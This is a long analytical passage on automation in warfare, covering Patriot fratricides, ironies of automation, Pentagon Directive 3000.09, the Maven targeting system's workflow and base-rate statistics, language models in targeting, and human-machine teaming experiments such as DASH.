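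Those figures help explain how a system can be nearly always right about friendly aircraft and still be dangerous to them. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but they made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements. The system hit one friendly aircraft for every 4.5 incoming missiles it engaged. At that ratio, firing at every such track would make sense only if shooting down a friendly aircraft were less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Two accidents are too few for a reliable rate, but the calculation shows why criteria written for heavy missile attacks worked badly when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

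Keeping a person in the loop would not have been a full remedy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado ordered the launch themselves, but they relied on a classification they had no good means of checking. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the system without working out what the remaining human job required, and then staffed it with people too inexperienced to question the machine. Crews can also make mistakes when the machine has the facts right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that the ship's system had correctly tracked as climbing.

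### The ironies of automation

Hawley's complaint was an old one. The 1951 report had warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it failed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed the point in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants such as chemical works and steel mills.

Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who typically have to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Vigilance research such as Mackworth's suggests that people cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. An operator who seldom does the task by hand loses the skill, yet she has to take over in the unusual conditions that demand the most skill. She also needs time to work out what the plant is doing. If engineers installed the computer because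 it decides better than she does, she has no obvious way to tell whether a given decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods turned this into an attack on the Fitts method in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". The method assumes that a designer can replace a person with a machine at one function without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods replied that the replacement creates new work, such as setting up the machine, interpreting its displays and working out which mode it is in. The officer at Karbala who ordered the launchers to ready would have had to keep track of such a mode.

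These arguments came more from field experience than from experiments. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues later combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the machine functioned properly, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, as it does when a Patriot crew lets the system choose what to engage.

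Most of those experiments used simplified tasks, so experts may not suffer in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear operators work in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails, so the size of the effect among experts remains uncertain. An air-defence crew in its first war may in any case have less relevant experience than a nuclear operator with years in the same plant.

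Evidence on fading skills is similarly mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may account for part of the fall.

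For armed forces, the criticism applies most strongly where a person really could take over. Against the missile that leaves 8 seconds, an officer could not do the whole job by hand, however much she practised. She still has to choose the rules, decide when to switch them on and notice when the situation in the air no longer resembles the one they were written for. A force that wants good automatic air defence has to train people for these tasks, and drills in reacting quickly do little to prepare them.

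### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. The first version (Department of Defense, 2012) required designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), keeps the phrase. When the first version came out, the Federation of American Scientists noted that it listed failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks, alongside coding errors and enemy interference.

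The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The phrase does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person could therefore satisfy it by setting the zones and switching on automatic mode. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit developing any particular system.

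Under those requirements, developers must test a weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Its displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, which is close to what the crew at Karbala lacked. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before a unit receives them.

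Much automatic air defence is exempt from that senior review, though the testing and design rules still apply. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, and some uncrewed ones against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects rather than people. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because such weapons guard a known place and have been used for decades, but their record includes the shootdowns of 2003.

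The directive leaves the central phrase undefined. It sets no maximum area or duration for an autonomous attack and no minimum accuracy, though it requires one official to oversee work on thresholds for risk and reliability. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. A flexible phrase is useful because the right level of human involvement differs between a ship under missile attack and a strike beside a village. But it also gives outsiders little basis for disputing a force's claim that its level was appropriate.

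The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a launcher detector on an analyst's screen, even if the commander strikes everything the detector marks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should expand to cover software that merges sensor data and selects targets, because much of the choice now happens there.

Officials have described the policy in conflicting ways. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He promised that a responsible person who understood the technology's limits would always be involved in deploying it, which is consistent with the directive's text. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive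 a human operator had always been in the loop when forces used autonomous capabilities, but the text contains no such rule.

American targeting doctrine has moved closer to Martell's position. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision approved in April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Bainbridge's objection applies directly to that monitoring.

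A new version of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would offset them if the rewrite shortened testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known.

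Congress may define the phrase first. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. The House committee's version is less extensive and defers more to the Pentagon. Negotiators are still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

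Any of these rules would need people to carry them out. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, and the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its uncrewed forces. A memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026) sets a start date of 1 October 2027.

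## The algorithm as a tool in finding targets

When the US military uses the Maven Smart System, its main software for finding targets, a person orders each strike, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire without an order. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, therefore classifies Maven as decision support. Enough of Maven's workflow is public to show how the military uses an algorithm as a tool.

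Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones filmed more than analysts could watch. To win approval, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on drone video. According to Lawfare, a white dot appeared on the screen during the demonstration whenever a particular object came into view. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, which connects such detections to other intelligence and to the approval of a strike. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun.

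### From data feed to strike order

Suppose the drone filming the long vehicle under the trees sends its video to Maven. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected to the system in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which cites a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Unnamed industry sources cited by CSIS say the number has since grown significantly. The data include satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

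The software puts all this on one map. Previously, an analyst might have gone from terminal to terminal collecting printouts, and Cukor says that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On the map, however, she can't tell at a glance how old an item is or who first reported it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said people in the field had told her that every piece of data carries a tag, so an analyst with time may be able to look up an item's history. She will never see some items, because Maven restricts data by role and security clearance. An empty patch of map can mean that nothing is there or that no sensor has covered the area.

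The next step is object detection, in which computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a military target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The analyst can confirm or correct the label on a boxed vehicle. She may overlook a vehicle that the model missed, because the boxes are meant to spare her from watching the rest of the video.

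Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS says that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer accuracy figures.

Fusion combines the detection with other intelligence. Maven might link the vehicle to a radio intercept from the same wood and to a database entry that lists the area as a missile brigade's hiding place. The analyst sees one possible target with three pieces of support, but she can't readily tell whether they are independent. If someone made the database entry last month from the same detector's output, the entry and the new detection are not independent evidence. An old entry also looks much like a new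 one on a map, and outdated intelligence appears to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right". Copying by hand wastes time and introduces errors, but each transfer also put the item in front of another person who might have questioned it.

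A targeting officer nominates the vehicle by selecting it on the screen, which starts a request for a strike. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that Central Command's spokesperson told her AI tools help generate "points of interest", a term that avoids calling the machine's output a target. The officer sees a location and a label, but not what in the picture led the model to label the vehicle a "launcher" rather than a "lorry". In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army targeter, sceptical at first, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item.

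The software then uses a recommendation algorithm to rank the aircraft, artillery or other units that could make the strike, and the officer compares them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, also lists munition stocks and past performance. The officer sees a short ranked list, without the units that the algorithm left out or the reasons for the order. If he wants the smallest possible blast because of the village, he has to find out whether blast size was a factor in the ranking.

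Human review and approval come last. The request goes up the chain of command with the proposed target and weapon, and whoever holds the authority approves or refuses it. This person can in principle open the original video on the same platform, which a paper file did not allow. But the request shows only the results of the earlier choices, not how uncertain the box, the link to the missile brigade and the shortlist of weapons were when the software produced them.

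Manson told Hendrix that the Maven developers' decision cycle had six points at which a human took part. With the software, computers replaced the human at three of them and left a person supervising at one. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, before language models were in regular use.

### What language models added

Computer vision marks objects in pictures. Language models made it possible to question the system in ordinary English, and they can also read text. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. CSIS has seen unpublished Palantir documents that describe assistants for analysing uploaded files, a way to build small functions without writing code, and a library of the rules on sharing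 intelligence with allies.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that the models can also process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what the enemy intends. An officer could ask whether similar vehicles have stopped in the same wood before, and get a paragraph in reply. She would then be relying on the model to have included every relevant sighting, because she couldn't tell from the paragraph whether any were missing.

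The more striking claims have weaker support. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The passage, as quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the system. Many outlets repeated the story, but that isn't independent confirmation. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes, without giving a source, that commanders can generate lists by type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

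The claim about legal work has the least support. Air Force Times states that Claude drafts "automated legal justifications for each strike" but gives no source. The Brennan Center says only that the Pentagon is "reportedly" using AI to evaluate whether the targeting is legal. When the first reports came out, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using Claude.

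Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives a more modest account. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude helps to synchronise Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Manson similarly told Bateman that language models were speeding up the process and were not finding targets through computer vision.

These accounts are compatible if detectors and databases supply the targets and the language model sorts them. Sorting still requires judgment, because ranking a launcher above a radar station by "strategic importance" requires a value for destroying each, which is B in the strike formula. The model supplies those values unless the commander's orders do.

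If the legal drafts exist, what the model is asked for matters a good deal. A request to justify a strike assumes that the strike is justified. The legal adviser would receive a fluent page on distinction and proportionality that left out any fact the model had failed to retrieve, such as new houses at the edge of the village. She could search for such facts, but only if she suspected they existed. The best case against the strike would probably be more useful to her than a justification.

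Claude may no longer be the model used for this work. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. That designation, which Anthropic has challenged in court, requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use.

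The Pentagon wants more of this kind of automation. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such project. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in March that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. He meant that no people would take part in producing or distributing it.

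### Searching for rare targets

Most vehicles in a search area are not launchers, which limits how confident a reviewer can be that a flagged vehicle is one. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and a detector flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
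| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the detector's 590 alerts, 95 are correct, or about 16 per cent. A seller could still truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. Most of the alerts are false because few of the vehicles are targets. The detector flags 95 of the 100 targets, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which produces 495 false alerts.

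The alerts are still useful. They cut the number of vehicles to review from 10,000 to 590 and raise the share of launchers from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6. But the reviewer now has to reject most of the alerts she sees. At three minutes per alert, reviewing all 590 would take her 29.5 hours.

A competent human check may not be enough. Suppose the reviewers judge 84 per cent of launchers and 84 per cent of other vehicles correctly, the accuracy figure for human analysts. They would keep about 80 of the 95 launchers and 79 of the 495 other vehicles, so about half of the vehicles they pass on would be harmless. Under the rule for when to strike, a probability of one half justifies an attack only if the benefit of hitting a launcher outweighs the harm of hitting a harmless vehicle, and few commanders would accept that it does beside a village. The real result could be worse, because the lorries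 that fool the detector are likely to be those that look most like launchers to people too.

A different kind of evidence can help more than a second look at the same picture. Suppose analysts pick up a certain radio signal near 80 per cent of launchers and only 5 per cent of other vehicles, whatever the vehicles look like. Requiring that signal as well leaves about 64 launchers and 4 other vehicles, so 94 per cent of the remaining targets are launchers, but 36 of the original 100 launchers have now been excluded. This is the statistical case for fusion, and it holds only if the picture and the signal are independent. When an analyst attributes a faint signal to the wood only because Maven has already marked a launcher there, the signal adds much less than the calculation assumes.

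The choice of where to search also affects the share of alerts that are correct. In a district where the 100 launchers stand among only 1,000 vehicles, the same detector raises 140 alerts, and 95 of them, or 68 per cent, are correct. An intelligence officer who knows where missile brigades tend to hide can therefore raise that share without changing the software.

The five missed launchers are the hardest to do anything about. They are somewhere among 9,410 vehicles without a box. If an analyst checked 1,000 of these at random, she would find about half a launcher on average, so spot checks in the field are a poor way to measure misses. Engineers have to use test footage in which they already know where the launchers are, and that footage may not look much like the forest now being searched.

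### Targets processed and targets struck

Maven's speed is the main argument for it, but the published figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 | Staff behind two targeting cells, one in recent exercises and one in the Iraq war of 2003 | Probasco |
| 1,000 an hour | A goal for decisions, including decisions to dismiss a target | Probasco |
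| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the system could process before and after language models | GZERO Media, from Manson |
| More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck in Iran | Terrill, from officials |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | Harper, from Stanley |

The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 has changed as writers have repeated it. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says that 20 soldiers handle a workload equivalent to that of 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion. Probasco's original claim is narrower. She writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, showed it could match the performance of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets, which a force must hit quickly or lose. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She doesn't say how performance was measured,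 and it is unclear from her wording whether the 2,000 worked in the cell or supported it from elsewhere.

The corps was also taking part in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The 20 also don't include the engineers, although at least 21 companies worked on the system and some of their staff sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The comparison is good evidence that a targeting cell can be much smaller than it used to be, but it doesn't show that one person now does the work of a hundred. It also doesn't yet refute Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast of bigger and more complex organisations, especially as the number of Maven users doubled in 2026.

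The figure of 1,000 an hour has also changed meaning. In Probasco's account, it was a rate army leaders hoped firing units would achieve. Tom's Hardware reports Whitworth as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which is a claim about the machine's output. A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared them equally and had no other work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, less than half the three minutes in the example above.

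The evidence for the reported rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets processed a day is thin. An anonymous NGA official in Manson's book is CSIS's source for a fivefold increase in speed from language models, and this may well be the same claim. CSIS doesn't explain what the official meant by speed, and "processed" could mean anything from reading a detection to completing a file on a target.

Processing a target, whatever the term covers, is different from striking it. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days average about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign settled. If Maven processed 5,000 targets on such a day, staff would have rejected or postponed more than nine in ten of them. But nobody has published a daily count of targets processed in Iran, so this ratio is only a guess.

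Counts of strikes are also weak evidence of how much Maven contributed, because aircraft and munitions limit how many targets a force can hit, and staffs can prepare many targets before a war begins. Manson herself cautioned that the thousand strikes on the first day were not necessarily due to AI. The counts also don't show how many of the targets the analysts had identified correctly.

### Are tools neutral?

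The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or quality of judgement, although its evidence concerns speed and staff numbers. On this view, Maven is a tool that helps commanders reach the same decisions faster.

That can't be quite right, because of the triage trap. In the example, 9,410 vehicles never come up for review. The order of the alerts also matters when time is short. If the reviewers can get through only 200 of the 590 alerts before the aircraft have to leave, the ranking has in effect ruled out the other 390 without anyone looking at them. Ranking easy targets first would lead to different strikes that day than ranking dangerous targets first, even with the same commander approving every strike.

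The options on the screen have a similar effect. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user selects a target and then compares the units that could strike it. The best response to the vehicle under the trees might be to send a second drone for a closer look, but that isn't on a menu of strike units. The commander can still order it, but she has to think of it herself, while she can choose a strike unit with a click.

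Maven also changed who does the filtering. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence branch and give AI directly to the people running operations. Probasco's interviewees described tension between the two groups as the project moved from analysing intelligence to directing fire. Cukor had a good reason, since slow intelligence had failed troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. But intelligence staff, whose job is to establish what is true, may ask different questions about a vehicle from operations staff, whose job is to hit it, and giving operations staff direct access to detections is a choice about how to make decisions.

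Defenders of the tool can reply that commanders relied on filtered information before it existed. Joshi writes in Defense One that several staff sections usually turn a database of thousands of possible targets into a war plan. A commander who reads the plan has seen very few of the images behind it. Earlier filters were also cruder. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock, but nobody reviewed the footage because there were too few analysts. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

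This reply is correct that commanders had no clear view for Maven to take away, but it does not show that the tool is neutral. If human staffs shaped decisions by filtering information, software that takes over the filtering shapes them too. The useful comparison is between human and software filtering, and neither is better in every respect.

A commander can ask an analyst why she thinks the vehicle is a launcher, and she may say that she isn't sure or that a colleague disagrees. The commander can't question the yellow box that a detector draws around the vehicle, and a language model asked for reasons may give plausible ones that had nothing to do with the detection. A faulty detector also makes the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, whereas analysts make different mistakes from one another. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of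 the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, according to a general quoted in Air Force Times. He blamed the training data.

Engineers can test software on thousands of pictures and correct it, which is harder to do with an officer's habits. During the development of Maven, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. Maven's records could help too, if they show what an approver opened before approving and how long she spent on it. Few headquarters could have reconstructed that from paper records. But the armed forces would have to examine Maven's records and be willing to publish what they found.

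The soldiers who switched off the algorithms noticed the problem partly because they could still judge the pictures themselves. A targeting officer who has only worked from yellow boxes would have less to compare the boxes with.

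## Partnership in planning

The vehicle under the trees either is a launcher or isn't, even if nobody learns which until later, but there is no single right way to stop the attacks on the airfield. The staff might hunt the launchers, put more air defences around the runway or move the aircraft to another base. Planners call each worked-out option a course of action. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe the usual sequence. The staff analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, test them in wargames or simulations, and put them to the commander, who picks one.

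Planners often go back and forth between these steps, so planning looks like a natural place for a partnership. A partner might notice that an officer's plan leaves the airfield without fighters at dawn and suggest moving the aircraft instead. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes machines that work "less like tools and more like teammates". Among the approaches it lists are adjustable autonomy, in which people can widen or narrow the machine's freedom to act, and mixed-initiative interaction, in which either side can start an action.

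According to the partnership model, person and machine share the initiative, can change how they split the work, can predict and redirect each other, and share an understanding of the aim.

### What a team player has to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) worked out what these claims would demand in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They started from the way people coordinate and found four basic requirements:

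- **A "Basic Compact".** The parties agree, often without saying so, to work together. They put the shared goal ahead of their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings and give warning before they drop out.
- **Mutual predictability.** Nobody can plan her own part without a fair idea of what the others will do.
- **Mutual directability.** Each party can change what the other is doing when priorities change.
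- **Common ground.** The parties share certain knowledge and assumptions, and keep checking that they still do.

Common ground is easy to overestimate, because people who have the same information on screen may not all have noticed it. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on the headquarters' shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check.

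The ten challenges apply these requirements to software, which should show what it is doing and will do next, detect signs that a person is in difficulty, and draw attention to important changes without sending too many messages. Klein and colleagues give the example of automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit, and then take over too late. Planning software could fail in the same way if it kept a strike plan feasible by trimming every aircraft's fuel reserve and gave no warning until the reserve was gone.

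Some of the demands conflict. Software that adapts to an officer's habits becomes harder for her to predict, and Klein and colleagues expect operators to be reluctant to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. This unpredictability is a direct drawback of letting the division of work shift. If the software sometimes does the fuel calculations and sometimes leaves them to her, she has to find out each time whose job they are. On a small task, that may take more time than the software saves.

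In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two basic properties such systems need. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. But a good tool can have both. A car's navigation system shows the next turn and accepts a new destination, yet few drivers consider it a partner. To be a partner, software would also have to work out what the officer knows and intends, and be able to question the aim.

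In 2004, Klein and colleagues judged that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such a compact. They thought future machines might join a team as a young child or novice can, taking instructions literally and anticipating poorly. Language models have since made part of this judgement out of date. A current model can restate an order in other words, ask which of two conflicting aims matters more, or report that a database did not respond. Getting it to warn people before it fails is harder. If the model loses an early instruction during a long task, it may carry on fluently without it.

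### Intent, limits and delegation

Armies already have a way of delegating to subordinates whom a commander can't supervise closely. Under mission command, which goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, the commander states her intent and the risk she will accept, and lets her subordinates decide how to achieve it. The intent covers the purpose of the operation, the general method and the end state. Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within those limits.

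In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to machines. Their title plays on "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They think the older phrase assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages its every move. They argue that as machines become more capable, the person's role moves from control to command.

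For the airfield, the commander might order the planning system to keep the runway open until Friday by suppressing the launchers in the northern woods, and to plan no strike within 500 metres of a village. The system would assign drones and aircraft, change the plan when the weather worsened, and alert her only if it could not keep the runway open within those limits.

This resembles automatic air defence, where officers also set limits in advance, but mission command delegates judgement as well as execution. An air-defence rule links listed criteria to an action, while a statement of intent is meant to guide a subordinate in cases that nobody listed. Suppose the launchers leave the woods and set up beside a hospital that the order doesn't mention. A good lieutenant would infer that the commander does not want a strike there, or would ask. In the strike formula, the lieutenant would be supplying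 a value for C, the harm of a mistake, that the commander never gave. A commander who applies mission command to a machine needs some reason to think that the machine would fill such gaps as she would.

Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command. For several, they answer "Yes and No", depending on the machine's abilities and role. Mutual trust is hard to assess. Under the Australian doctrine they use, it depends on competence in the assigned task, which testing can establish for a machine. But the subordinate must also trust the commander. A lieutenant who thinks an order reckless can say so, and a commander who knows her lieutenants will speak up can give looser orders.

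The same doctrine lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and making decisions and leading as things she does. She can delegate some decisions to a planning system and remain accountable for the result. Unlike a program, a lieutenant who ignores the limits can also be court-martialled. If a force replaces the lieutenant with a program, it has to decide who takes on his share of the responsibility, for example the officer who certified the program for that task.

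The proposal seems safer for drafting a plan than for carrying one out. The commander can review a draft before anyone acts on it, so if the system has misread her intent, the mistake wastes time. If the system assigns strikes on its own, she may not discover the mistake until the strikes have caused damage.

### The DASH experiments

The main public test of human-machine teaming in planning is a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For each round, teams of programmers, mostly from companies, spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas writing software alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has broken the command process into 52 choices. Each of the 2025 rounds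 addressed one part of that process.

| Round | What the software did | Published result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Listed the possible, permitted and desirable actions against an object | Average decision time fell seven-fold | People with software and people without it |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes; ten options against three | Software and people |
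| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | 97 per cent viable for the best tool; 48 per cent for people, who took about 19 minutes | Software and people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | One officer's account of working with and without software |

The last column matters because a test of software against people does not measure how well they work together. DASH-1 has the clearest result for a human-machine team. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025), an Air Force public-affairs writer, reports that battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. The team's average decision time fell to one-seventh, and the software's errors were on a par with human error. Practice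 may account for part of the gain because the run with existing tools came first, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. Henley gives neither the number of participants nor the team's error rate with the software.

In DASH-2, the software had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. A Space Force general involved in the series told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software generated options in roughly 8 seconds, while the operators needed 16 minutes. It produced ten options to the operators' three, but some of the ten were not viable. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. He expected a person would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future".

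The published figures for DASH-2 don't agree. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain in speed, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines were "sixteen-fold faster". He also reported a thirty-fold increase in the number of solutions, but going from three options to ten is only about a three-fold increase. A participating airman said the work took about 10 minutes without software. The officials may have been describing different tools or counting different things, but none of these accounts explains the differences.

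Checking the options also reduces the time saved. If an officer needs one minute per option, ten options take her ten minutes, so the software saves about 6 of the original 16 minutes. She could stop at the first viable option. If 70 per cent are viable, she will need 1.4 checks on average and finish in about a minute and a half, but then most of the extra options add nothing. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem, or five hours of checking. In practice she would look at the top few, so the software's ranking would matter much more than the number of solutions.

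The department adds that accuracy was comparable to people's after only two weeks of development, and that one correction to an algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

### Reading the 97 per cent

In DASH-3, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write whole courses of action for tasks such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Ohlund says in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Ohlund also says that 97 per cent of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options people wrote.

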